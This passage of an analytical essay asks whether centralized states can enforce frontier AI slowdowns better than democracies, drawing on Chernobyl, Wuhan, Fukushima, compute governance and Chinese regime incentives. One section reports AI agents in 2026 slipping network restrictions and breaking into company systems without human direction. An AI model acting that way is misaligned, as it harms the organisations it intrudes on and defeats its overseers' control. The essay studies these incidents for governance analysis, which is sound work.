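# Whether centralized state control makes frontier AI slowdowns easier to enforce

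## The claim and what enforcing a slowdown involves

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building them. Companies in the United States and China do most of that work. Some researchers and officials fear that these systems could help people make biological weapons, escape human control, or speed up the development of even more capable systems, and they want governments to be able to slow the work down. A slowdown is any enforced reduction in the pace at which companies build or release frontier AI. A halt is a slowdown that completely stops a stated activity, temporarily or permanently.

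Some people hold that centralized state control makes a slowdown in frontier AI easier to enforce. By centralized state control, they mean a small leadership's power to direct firms, officials and resources without consent from courts, legislatures or voters. They contrast this with a market democracy, a state with contested elections and independent courts, in which private firms build frontier AI. Opponents answer that concentrated power keeps bad news hidden, ties the state to its AI companies and gives foreign governments little reason to believe the state's promises. China and the United States are the usual examples of the two systems, though neither is a pure case.

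### The case for central control

The argument for centralized control starts with how easily a government can order a slowdown. In a market democracy, a president who wants to stop a training run may need a new statute. The company can ask a judge to suspend the order during the lawsuit, and its owners can fund the campaigns of politicians who promise to lift it. A leadership that faces no independent court or contested election has far fewer people to persuade.

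A centralized state also has more ways to apply pressure. Where state banks supply the credit, a state company runs the grid, officials allocate scarce chips and the police decide who may leave the country, the leadership can starve a project of resources without proving that it broke a rule. Managers who have watched the state ruin other firms tend to comply early and do more than the rules require, because they don't want to risk crossing an unclear limit. On this view, the threat is usually enough to make companies comply, and the state seldom has to carry it out.

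The blunt version of the argument is that an American company may do a thing until somebody bans it, while a Chinese company that does the wrong thing risks closure and its managers risk prison. People who argue this way often add that Party officials, unlike shareholders, have no profits to protect and so are more likely to act for safety. This is a separate and weaker claim. Someone can believe that the Chinese leadership could stop its companies with a single order and still doubt that it would do so at the right time or for the right reason.

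The argument is older than AI. The philosopher Hans Jonas published *The Imperative of Responsibility* in German in 1979, with ecological collapse and biotechnology in mind. He held that nobody may stake humanity's existence on the outcome of an action, and that forecasts of doom should therefore outweigh forecasts of bliss. He then asked what sort of government could impose the resulting austerity. Dinneen (2014) recounts in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* that Jonas wondered whether a modified Marxist regime might handle the danger better than a liberal, capitalist one. Jonas credited Marxism with a spirit of frugality and an ability to inspire sacrifice, and he wrote of the possible need for a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights".

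Readers still disagree about how much of this Jonas meant. *Hans Jonas' Vision of Responsible Politics for the Technological Civilization* interprets his ethics as a defence of total governmental control. The political theorist Kerry Whiteside complained that Jonas had compared real democracies with an idealized communism. Dinneen replies that Jonas did discuss the troubles of actual communist states, and that he raised the prospect of tyranny to frighten people into restraint while they could still choose it. This reading is charitable, since Jonas also wrote that the solution would come "freely if possible, compelled if necessary", which sounds like more than a rhetorical device. On either reading, Jonas assumes away most of the difficulty in his phrase about tyranny, which describes a tyrant who already has good intentions and good information. Dinneen himself asks whether history offers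 a single example of such a tyrant.

### Two questions that the debate runs together

The question here is whether leaders who already want a slowdown have more power to enforce it under centralized control. The overall likelihood of a slowdown also depends on whether leaders hear of the danger and, if they do, whether they decide to race ahead anyway. Someone could therefore agree that centralized control makes a slowdown easier to enforce and still think one is more likely to happen in a market democracy.

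The two questions also require different evidence. A list of swift, harsh bans shows how a state behaves once its leaders have decided to act. It omits cases in which a mid-level official did not pass on a warning, and cases in which leaders read the warning but preferred growth. The list therefore can't show how likely restraint is overall, because it includes only cases in which the hardest part, getting leaders to decide on restraint, was already over.

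Opinions differ on whether authoritarian leaders would want a slowdown. The physicist Max Tegmark argues that the Chinese Communist Party has good reason to stop companies from building something it could not control, while *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) warns that regimes whose legitimacy rests on economic growth are at risk when growth fails.

### What a state would have to control

Even a government determined to slow AI development needs a practical means of enforcing the slowdown. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sets out what governments would need to restrain AI development if they one day came to think it too dangerous. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, California.

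His plan rests on a compute threshold, a legal limit on how much computation a developer may use to train a model. To enforce it, states move all clusters of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres and use monitoring mechanisms on the hardware to check that nobody is running a forbidden training job. They track new chips from the factory so that only monitored sites receive them. They also restrict research that would undermine the limit, such as work on training equally capable models with less computation or on spreading one training run across many small sites. They let other states check all of these measures.

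Parts of the plan are more practical than they sound. A small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and relatively few large data centres hold the great majority of the world's AI computing power. Barnett judges new chips considerably easier to track than chips already sold, some of which smugglers have moved without leaving records. Most AI chips are in American data centres, which complicates any simple ranking of regimes. The US government has authority over those data centres, if it can agree to use it, while the Chinese government has none, however freely it can act at home.

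Models that already exist are much harder to control. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the processors AI developers rely on, but a single cluster of a few GPUs can run the finished model. The weights of the largest open models (the numbers that make up a trained model) take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable disk. Training also leaves many copies on many chips, so a developer who deletes every copy of a dangerous model cannot prove it. Once such a model exists, the government has to monitor inference, the everyday running of models, on small clusters as well as large ones. Barnett concludes that preventing the training would take far fewer resources.

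The word "pause" covers several measures that demand very different things of officials. The least demanding is suspending a release, which means telling a company not to sell access to a finished model or publish its weights. The government has to reach only the few firms that own such models, and a telephone call might be enough. But the company still has the model and can use it internally, perhaps to help build the next one. A single theft or leak of the weights would also permanently defeat the order.

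Capping training comes earlier, before there is a trained model to steal. It requires much more inspection by the state, because officials must know where the chips are and how their owners are using them.

Restricting research means controlling what people work on. Barnett suggests that governments keep track of researchers and interview them regularly, but this fails if the researchers move to a country that will not cooperate. He is somewhat reassured that few people can currently advance the frontier, since a secret programme that recruited them would probably attract notice. The small number of capable researchers would no longer help if AI systems learned to do the research. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human involvement, worries him partly because interviews with human researchers would then miss most of the work.

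A cap on training will not work for long unless the government also limits research. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After two years, the same capability would need a ninth of the original computation at the low estimate and a 3,600th at the high one. A fixed cap would soon allow the models it was meant to stop. Barnett expects governments to need at least some limits on research for any restraint lasting more than a few months.

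Barnett thinks a mild slowdown requires largely the same enforcement machinery as a halt, because a government that wants to slow training by half, or to require certain safety techniques, must still be able to see who is training what. He makes an exception for governments that will accept much less certainty, for example by relying on lawsuits after the fact or on companies' own reports.

He also grades the ways governments could lose control by how reversible they are. He considers AI companies' political influence and tampering with chip monitors reversible. Chips dispersed without records would be difficult to recover. He considers algorithmic progress and the creation or release of a dangerous model almost impossible to undo. These grades are one researcher's judgement, but if they are even roughly right, the value of a quick order depends heavily on when leaders learn of the problem.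 An order that takes a day instead of a year is a great advantage before a dangerous model exists, but much less of one after somebody has posted the weights online.

### Regime type, intervention and capacity

Most of Barnett's list involves counting, inspecting and keeping records, which an authoritarian government is not automatically good at, and very little of it involves giving orders. Calling a state "authoritarian" tends to blur three separate features. Regime type is how rulers gain and lose office, and what limits them while they hold it. State intervention is how far the government owns, finances or directs businesses. State capacity is the government's practical ability to find out what is happening and carry out its decisions. These features don't always go together, since a democracy can ration materials and run factories in wartime, and a dictatorship can lack the staff to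 count its own data centres.

In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished despotic power, the range of things a ruling elite may do without routine negotiation with groups outside the state, from infrastructural power, the capacity to reach into society and put decisions into effect across the whole territory. He illustrated despotic power with the Red Queen, who can shout "off with his head" and get her wish, provided that the person is at hand. Her subjects are fairly safe when they are out of her sight. Modern states can enforce decisions on people their rulers never see. For example, they deduct tax from wages before the worker receives the money, which no state could do before about 1850.

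Mann combines the two dimensions into four ideal types. Feudal states are low on both. Imperial states, such as ancient Rome, have strong despotic power but weak reach. Bureaucratic states, which include capitalist democracies, have great reach but little despotic power. Authoritarian states are high on both, and Mann thought that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union tended towards this type. But he suspected that each had traded away some reach for its despotic power, and he observed that neither mobilized its society in the Second World War as fully as "despotically weak" Britain did. He makes this observation in parentheses, without figures, and calls his claims about industrial societies tentative. It shows that unchecked command and effective reach may conflict, but not that they generally do.

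Mann's essay also contains one of the better arguments for centralized control. He says capitalist democracies are strong against individuals and weak groups but feeble against dominant ones. The companies that build frontier AI are rich and well connected, and Barnett expects them to lobby against restraint, as they already lobby against regulation. If Mann is right, a market democracy is weak against the very companies a slowdown would have to restrain. In Mann's account, such interests also exist in authoritarian states, where they compete for direct control of the state. Later work on his terms, such as *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018), treats infrastructural power as reciprocal, meaning that companies can influence the state through the same channels it uses to reach them. The same article warns that a democracy's reach can be used for despotic ends in wartime, so infrastructural and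 despotic power are less separate in practice than in theory.

Another consideration is how many people can block an order. The political scientist George Tsebelis defined a veto player in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) as an individual or collective body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. In *Veto Players* (2002), he built a general theory on this definition, arguing that large policy changes become impossible when there are many veto players, their views lie far apart, and each is internally united.

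By Tsebelis's count, democracies can have many veto players, as the United States and Italy do, or only one, as Britain and Greece do. A British government with a solid majority could therefore forbid large training runs without a second body's consent. Tsebelis also points out that many veto players produce stable policy, whereas a single one makes change possible without guaranteeing it. This weakens the case for central control once a halt is in place. A leader who can impose a halt alone can also lift it alone, over a bad quarter's growth figures or a rumour about a rival. If a halt needed the consent of several bodies, ending it normally does too, so the obstacles that delayed the law begin to protect it. The theory is about legislation, so this protection is weaker where a legislature has already given emergency powers to a president or an agency.

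Tsebelis quotes two other political scientists, Weaver and Rockman, who list ten capabilities that every government needs. These include imposing losses on powerful groups, carrying out policies effectively after deciding on them, keeping policies stable long enough to work, and maintaining international commitments. A slowdown would draw on all four, and a government may be good at one and poor at another.

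### The steps of a slowdown

A slowdown requires several steps. Somebody notices the danger, and the warning reaches the leaders. The leaders decide they want a slowdown and give a binding order. Companies and officials comply, and the order stays in force for as long as the danger lasts.

All figures in this example are invented. State A has centralized control and State B is a market democracy. Each number is the probability that a step succeeds, given that all earlier steps have succeeded.

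| Step | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Wanting | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ordering | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Complying | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Lasting | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| All five (product) | 0.0945 | 0.096 |

State A is nearly twice as good at turning a wish into an order, but its overall chance of a lasting slowdown is 9.45 per cent, practically the same as State B's 9.6 per cent.

The example also distinguishes the power to enforce a slowdown from the overall likelihood of one. Once leaders want a slowdown, State A succeeds with a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.378, and State B with 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24, so State A is clearly the better enforcer. But its leaders come to want a slowdown with a probability of only 0.25, against 0.4 in State B, which makes the overall probabilities nearly equal, at 0.0945 for State A and 0.096 for State B.

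Different invented numbers could put a different state ahead. If State A's chance of noticing rose from 0.5 to 0.6, its total would rise to 0.1134 and it would lead. Raising its power to give orders from 0.9 to a perfect 1 would bring the total only to 0.105. The numbers therefore cannot settle which kind of state does better, but they do show why an argument based only on the power to give orders is incomplete, since a state that is already strong there has little more to gain from it. The steps may also affect one another, which the table does not show. Fear that makes a manager obey promptly may also make that manager slow to report that a model has behaved dangerously.

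Convincing rivals is a sixth step, but it also affects wanting a slowdown and making it last. Leaders who expect a foreign competitor to carry on will hesitate to stop their own companies. Suspicion also grows as a halt continues, with some reason. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheats in secret could catch up with the frozen frontier faster than before. Barnett concludes that sustained restraint of almost any kind implies verification, in which one state checks that another is keeping a commitment. Even a leadership that can silence every objection at home still has to satisfy foreign governments, which it cannot command.

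## Whether warnings reach the people who can order a stop

A slowdown begins when someone notices a danger and the warning reaches a person who can act on it. In frontier AI, the first to notice will often be an engineer or a tester, several ranks below anyone who can stop a training run and even further from a head of government. The people in between may have reasons to soften the warning or withhold it.

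### Why bad news gets stuck

Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a subordinate's interests differ from his superior's and the superior sees only part of what the subordinate does. Suppose the manager of a power plant finds a serious fault. If he reports it, his superiors blame him, and he suffers a penalty of R. If he hides it, he risks a heavier penalty, C, but only if they find out some other way, which has a probability of p. A manager who cares only about his career will report the fault when p × C is greater than R. Suppose, for illustration, that R is 2 and C is 10. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the average penalty for hiding the fault is 1, less than the 2 for reporting it, so he keeps quiet. If the chance is one in two, the average penalty for hiding it is 5, so he reports it.

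A ruler can't fix this just by punishing failure harshly, because that tends to raise R along with C. The chance of discovery matters more, and in a closed hierarchy it is low because the superior learns about the plant mainly from the manager, or from officials whom the fault would also embarrass. Each extra rank makes bad news less likely to reach the top. If five officials in a row each pass it on four times out of five, it gets there about one time in three.

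Journalists, judges and opposition politicians make it more likely that officials' lies will be discovered, even when the people at the top don't know where to look. But a reporter who exposes lying officials informs the public as well as the ruler, which is a problem for an autocrat. Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin modelled this trade-off in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009). In their model, free media let a dictator see which officials are doing badly, which gives all of them a reason to work, but also make it more likely that citizens will learn how badly he governs and remove him.

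His choice depends on where his money comes from. A ruler with oil revenue can pay his supporters even if his officials are incompetent, so he gains little from a free press. Without oil, he needs a working economy and therefore competent officials, and he will tolerate more criticism to get them. The three economists tracked countries over time and found, as their theory predicts, that media were less free in oil-rich economies, especially in non-democracies. But the theory concerns the everyday quality of government, and a journalist can inspect a road or a school much more easily than a training run.

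Rulers also look for ways around the trade-off. In China, journalists at the state news agency, Xinhua, write confidential bulletins for officials as well as news for the public. The bulletins give leaders a second source of information, but the journalists depend on the same Party for their careers. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI is more likely to mislead rulers than to inform them better, because it learns from data that fearful officials and self-censoring citizens have already distorted.

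### The fault in the Chernobyl reactor

During a test on 26 April 1986, a power surge destroyed Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked its safety advisory group, INSAG, to explain the accident. INSAG wrote two reports, and the second, *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), corrected much of the first.

The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design that used water to cool the fuel and graphite to sustain the chain reaction. It had two dangerous flaws. First, when the cooling water boiled into steam, the reaction could speed up, which made more heat and more steam. According to the design documents, the reaction would slow down instead. Second, the rods that operators lowered into the core to stop the reaction each had a length of graphite below the part that absorbs neutrons. When operators had pulled a rod all the way out,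 the graphite hung in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out that water, which had been absorbing neutrons, and the reaction at the bottom of the core briefly grew stronger. An emergency shutdown could therefore begin by increasing the power.

Soviet engineers had met both problems before. In 1975 an accident at Unit 1 of the Leningrad plant indicated that a local surge in the reaction could damage an RBMK. The organisations that ran the plants exchanged little information, so the staff at Chernobyl never learned what had caused the accident. They did get a new rule, which according to Nuclear Engineering International required the chief engineer's permission to keep running if the reserve of control rods fell below 26, and a shutdown if it fell below 15. The staff thought the rule was about spreading power evenly through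 the core. INSAG concluded that they did not know a low reserve also made the steam effect much worse, and this made the rule easier to treat lightly.

Engineers discovered the rod flaw in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants about it and promised design changes but made none. The engineering organisation announced limits on withdrawing rods, but nobody imposed them. Many people believed the dangerous conditions would never arise. Almost exactly those conditions arose on the night of the Chernobyl accident, when nearly all the rods were out of the core.

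A warning can travel far through a hierarchy without reaching anyone whose job is to act on it. Secrecy, the explanation people often give, fits Leningrad better than Ignalina. The Ignalina finding circulated among designers, plant operators and regulators, but INSAG judged that they had not fully understood it and had essentially ignored it. The Soviet Union had no independent regulator with the power to insist on a repair despite the pressure to produce electricity.

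Secrecy mattered more after the accident. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts mainly blamed the operators. They conceded some design faults, including the steam effect (*Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, Los Angeles Times), but did not mention the rods. INSAG found their account plausible and repeated it. Foreign analysts then struggled to reproduce the surge from the published data, looked for another cause and found the rod effect. Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987.

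INSAG-7 shifted blame towards the design and the safety regime. Some of what the first account called violations had broken no rule, such as running the reactor below 700 megawatts. INSAG still thought the operators had acted very unwisely, and it did not claim to be certain what started the surge. But it said it was "reprehensible" that people had known about the rod flaw for so long without fixing it.

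### Wuhan, from December 2019 to 20 January 2020

China had already tried to solve this problem. After the SARS epidemic of 2002–3, it built a web-based system that, as Yanzhong Huang explains, let frontline health workers report an outbreak directly to the national disease control centre, the China CDC. Officials described the system as immune from meddling, according to a New York Times report that Energy Bulletin reposted. But an inspection of eight provinces and regions, which the legislature's standing committee began in 2018, had found weak links in frontline disease control, especially at local CDCs (Yang 2026).

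Most of the dates that follow come from Oxford University Press's *A chronology of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, China* (2024), which draws on a book by the political scientist Dali Yang. By 27 December, clinicians at several Wuhan hospitals had reported unexplained pneumonia to local CDCs, and a company in Guangzhou had identified a new coronavirus in a patient's sample. On 29 December, Dr Zhang Jixian and her hospital reported seven cases to the city and provincial health commissions. Three of the patients belonged to one family, which hinted that people were infecting each other.

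On 30 December the city's health commission ordered hospitals to submit their cases and keep the matter secret, but the order leaked online the same day. Late that evening Gao Fu, the head of the China CDC, learned of the outbreak from social media rather than through the direct reporting system, which sends reports to his agency. The next day the city announced 27 cases of pneumonia but did not mention a new coronavirus.

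The authorities then punished people who had spoken about the outbreak. On 1 January, Wuhan police announced that they had punished eight "rumormongers" for linking it to SARS, and national television broadcast the news a day later. A national health official told the Wuhan Institute of Virology not to release its data. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* (2020) recounts that on 3 January, police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had discussed the cases with other medical workers in an online chat group. "Doctors in Wuhan were afraid," Yang told the Associated Press, whose investigation The Standard reprinted as *China did not warn of likely virus pandemic for six crucial days*.

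The definition of a case was a less visible filter on information. On 30 December, investigators had limited it to people exposed to the Huanan Seafood Market and their family members. From 4 January, only patients who had been exposed to the market could move to the hospital that treated the new disease. Clinicians at another hospital had found three infected relatives who had never been to the market. The definition excluded people who caught the virus from another patient but had no personal or family link to the market, so the official figures left out much of the evidence of person-to-person spread. On 5 January the city announced 59 cases and "no clear evidence" of such spread.

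On 9 January, Wuhan University's Zhongnan Hospital entered two cases into the national system, which showed that the submission had succeeded, but the cases then disappeared. Two days later, the city stated that investigators had found no new infections since 3 January. The Associated Press found that hundreds of patients went to hospitals in Wuhan and elsewhere between 5 and 17 January, but could not establish whether local officials had failed to report cases or national officials had failed to record them.

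By then the alarm had reached Beijing. Xi Jinping gave instructions about the outbreak on 7 January, but the government has never published them in detail. On 14 January national health officials warned of a major public health event in a closed conference call, according to the Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China's COVID-19 Response*. The next day they sent provincial authorities 63 pages of confidential documents to act on within five hours of receipt, while city officials told the public that the risk of sustained spread between people was low. On the evening of 20 January, Dr Zhong Nanshan confirmed on national television that people were infecting each other and that 14 medical staff had caught the virus.

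Accounts differ on how the reporting system failed. A public health expert told the South China Morning Post, in *Coronavirus*, that nobody had used the system during December. Caixin's *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020) reports that laboratory results entered the disease control system that month but triggered no response. On either account, the doctors noticed in time. The New York Times report found that hospitals had deferred to local health officials, who withheld cases to avoid sending bad news upward. In terms of the plant manager's choice, the software gave doctors a direct line to Beijing but did not lower R, because local officials still held power over the hospitals.

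The most extensive international review is The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response's *COVID-19* (2021). The panel praised the diligence of Wuhan's clinicians and traced three routes by which the World Health Organization (WHO) heard of the outbreak on 31 December, two of which began with press coverage of the leaked order. It also found the international alert system too slow. Its companion narrative, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), added that information about cases had not been available quickly enough. The panel was not wholly detached from the WHO. The Los Angeles Times noted in *China, WHO should have acted faster to stop COVID-19 pandemic, panel says* (2021) that the head of the WHO had chosen the panel's two chairs and that both had earlier ties to the organisation.

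The Deccan Herald's *25 days that changed the world* cites an early study which projected that China would have had 66 per cent fewer cases if officials had acted a week sooner, and 95 per cent fewer if they had acted three weeks sooner.

Until about the second week of January, information was failing to reach national officials. From 14 January at the latest, they were alarmed but did not tell the public. Filtering explains only the first part of the delay. For AI, keeping the public uninformed may matter less, because leaders can order a company to stop without announcing why. But other laboratories with similar systems would still be unaware of the danger.

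Public warnings did not ensure that democracies responded well. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, and the panel called the month that followed "a lost month" for most countries. The United States declared a national emergency on 13 March. Vietnam, a one-party state, had told its health ministry on 16 January to produce an action plan urgently. A closed system may have been able to react quickly partly because news from abroad does not have to pass up through the government's own hierarchy.

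### Drexel and Kelley's argument about China

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applied this history to AI in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023). They pointed out that the worst nuclear accident of the Cold War came from poor safety at an obscure power station while the superpowers were focused on each other's missiles. They feared that rivalry over AI could likewise distract governments from the risk of an accident.

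In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, by Joe Webster, Drexel and Kelley explained why they singled out China. Kelley described a loose safety culture in which the promise of a technology nearly always outweighs its risks. She cited figures of about 80 per cent of Chinese people and about 35 per cent of Americans who were more hopeful than worried about AI. The government also has a record of mishandling crises and then suppressing public memory of them, which they call "disaster amnesia". Whistleblowers have essentially no protection, and Kelley noted that the authorities had harassed, detained or discredited people who raised the alarm over contaminated blood in the 1990s, over SARS and over COVID-19. Potential whistleblowers can therefore expect that speaking up will bring a severe backlash and have little effect.

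The point about whistleblowers is the strongest, because Wuhan supports it directly. The survey figures are weaker evidence, since public enthusiasm for a technology is a poor guide to how its engineers handle a fault. "Amnesia" also needs qualifying, because China did learn something from SARS and spent heavily on a reporting system in response. But it did not give doctors enough independence from local officials to use the system against those officials' wishes. The NZ Herald, in another reprint of New York Times reporting, describes a brief period early in the epidemic when Chinese journalists exposed many of these problems, until censors stopped them.

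Drexel and Kelley also compare China's failures with the standards that they hope democracies will set. Actual democratic failures make a fairer comparison.

### Missed warnings in open societies

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that the disaster was man-made, and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the company that ran the plant. It found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut all power to the plant. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, also blamed habits of obedience and a reluctance to question authority.

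Fukushima's resemblance to Chernobyl suggests that elections and a free press are not enough to ensure that warnings lead to action. Japan had both, and 25 years to study the Soviet accident, yet the people who knew about a fatal weakness left it in place. A regulator that is close to the company it oversees can keep a warning from going further even without censorship.

The American company OpenAI missed a warning in 2026. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises what happened between May and July, when OpenAI was training and testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents got around restrictions on their network access and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May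 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

The engineers in that account had the signal but did not grasp what it meant, much as Soviet engineers had failed to grasp the importance of Ignalina. Nothing in the account suggests that they feared punishment. In Wuhan's hospitals the obstacle was fear, and many doctors there understood what they were seeing. Protecting whistleblowers would have helped those doctors, but it would have done little for an engineer who did not know there was anything to report.

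After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the tests dated back to April, so Anthropic had not noticed the incidents for about three months.

A crude comparison of delays does not show that warnings travel faster in open societies. The Soviet Union took about four years to acknowledge the rod flaw abroad after it was discovered at Ignalina. OpenAI took about two months to understand the traffic it had seen. In Wuhan, 24 days passed between the laboratory finding of 27 December and Zhong's broadcast. But an epidemic fills hospital wards and cannot stay hidden for long, while a fault in a reactor or an AI model may give no outward sign until it does serious damage.

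### Who can publish afterwards

Open societies have a clearer advantage after a failure. Japan's commission had legal powers to investigate and could accuse the government in print. Hugging Face, the victim in the OpenAI case, disclosed the intrusion on 16 July 2026, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to accounts that OpenAI and Fortune published in August. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation that month. OpenAI paused some training after the incident. In September, a United Nations scientific panel warned that stopping this incident gave no assurance that humans could control more capable systems.

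Insiders at AI laboratories could also speak out. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, kept his job after putting the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than ten per cent. In Wuhan, by contrast, police reprimanded a doctor for discussing a few pneumonia cases with other medical workers.

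Publishing an incident helps others with the same problem learn from it. Anthropic looked for incidents of its own because OpenAI had disclosed some. According to the foreword to INSAG-7, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to far-reaching changes in the United States, but the Soviet Union did not act on its lessons. Closed states still face some correction, but it tends to come from outside. Foreign analysts worked out the flaw in the Soviet control rods, and much of the world first heard about the outbreak in Wuhan through a leak.

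This advantage depends on being able to learn from early accidents. If a series of smaller accidents reveals the dangers, a country that publishes its failures should get steadily better at noticing them. But if nobody can undo the first serious accident, such as the release of a dangerous model, even an excellent inquiry will come too late to prevent the harm.

In market democracies, warnings must also get from private companies to the government. News of the traffic had to pass from OpenAI's engineers up through the company before any government could hear of it. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that outsiders at most laboratories can ask questions, issue warnings or publish, but cannot stop anything. A centralized leadership could put its own inspectors inside a laboratory and demand daily reports. That would shorten the route from the engineer to the person who can order a stop, if the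 inspectors understood what they saw and were not afraid to report it.

China already requires companies to report some incidents, mostly under general rules on cybersecurity. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop producing it, correct the model and inform the authorities. Broader rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, took effect on 1 November 2025. They give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report incidents above a set severity, and most other network operators four hours. Operators who conceal an incident face heavier penalties, and those who took proper precautions and report promptly may receive leniency.

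In the terms of the plant manager's choice, the 2025 rules sensibly raise C and lower R. But they grade incidents largely by the harm done, such as disrupted services, leaked data or financial loss. Puzzling traffic from a test, like the traffic OpenAI's engineers saw in May, would probably fall below the reporting threshold until somebody understood it. The reports go to officials, who decide what the public hears. Individuals may also report incidents through a hotline. Like the system China built after SARS, it lets them reach the authorities directly but leaves them dependent on their employer.

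## Whether an authoritarian government would want to slow down

Suppose the leaders of an authoritarian state learn that the next generation of AI systems might escape human control, and they have to decide whether to hold their companies back. Much depends on how the decision would affect regime security, meaning the ruling group's survival in power. This is different from the safety of the country, and a danger that could kill many people without threatening the rulers' power may worry them less than a chatbot that repeats forbidden history. Observers of China disagree about whether regime security favours restraint or speed.

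### The fear of losing control

Max Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, which wrote an open letter in 2023 asking laboratories to pause the development of advanced AI. In a December 2024 CNBC report, he argued that China has little incentive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that can outsmart humans. He reasoned that the Communist Party wants above all to stay in control and nobody knows how to control AGI, so the Party should want to prevent it even if the United States did not exist. Tegmark hopes that both governments will restrain their own companies purely to protect themselves. They would then both have reason to press everyone else to stop, since neither could be sure that North Korea wasn't building AGI.

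Tegmark's argument is attractive because it assumes only that the tyrant is selfish and well informed, whereas Jonas's argument required a well-informed tyrant with good intentions.

Tegmark supports this with a story he heard from Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI. Musk said he told Chinese officials in early 2023 that if somebody built a superintelligence, it would control China in place of the Party. By Tegmark's account, some of the officials had never thought of this, and China issued its first AI regulations within a month. The story is second-hand, and the claim about the first regulations doesn't fit the record. Chinese companies had been reporting details of their algorithms to the government since 2022, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a reprint of New York Times reporting. The 2023 rules on generative AI dealt largely with what chatbots may tell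 the public.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told CNBC that she would not count on China to limit its AI out of fear for Party rule. She said people had made similar predictions about the internet, and all had proved false. She expected China to try to dominate AGI while restricting what it may do at home. The Party did once see the internet as a threat to its survival, then brought it under control through censorship and a tight hold on the largest internet companies. But a network follows its operators' instructions, and Tegmark is worried about a system that would not. The internet's history is therefore better evidence that Chinese leaders will expect to control AI than that they will succeed, and if they expect to control it, they are likely to go ahead with it.

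In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Scott Veitch concludes that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. These states guide behaviour largely through threats, but they cannot jail an AI agent or frighten it into a confession, and it can copy itself or move abroad. It can imitate the loyalty and willingness to sacrifice that such regimes also depend on, but it cannot feel them. If AI saves as much labour as its makers promise, the regime will also have to manage many redundant and disaffected citizens.

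His case is theoretical, and he understates what a state can do while AI still depends on people and buildings. The police can arrest engineers or cut the power to a data centre. He does not predict that authoritarian governments will slow down, because he thinks competition draws them into the race along with everyone else. He considers democracies equally unable to control the technology. A leader can accept his argument and still prefer the gains of the next five years.

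Chinese leaders have warned about losing control of AI. In January 2026 Xi Jinping told officials that AI must not "spiral out of control" and that China must act early to prevent problems. Premier Li Qiang warned of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology" at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian that year (The Standard, *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*). The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system for managing AI risks (Castillo and Chan 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, Associated Press).

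These warnings may concern two different things. Tegmark warns that people could lose control of an AI system. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, stressed the danger that unchecked misuse of AI poses to political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure, according to the Bulgarian news report *Китай отговори* (Vesti.bg). In his account, the Party could lose control of people who have AI. A leader with that worry would want censorship and identity checks on users, and might see no need for smaller training runs. Xi's January speech was mixed. He compared AI to the steam engine and electricity and, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), called for faster progress in home-grown technology.

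### What a regime gains from speed

AI can help a regime suppress protest. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tested this in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They combined Chinese government contracts for facial-recognition AI with data on the contractors and on local unrest. Local authorities bought more of the technology after unrest broke out.

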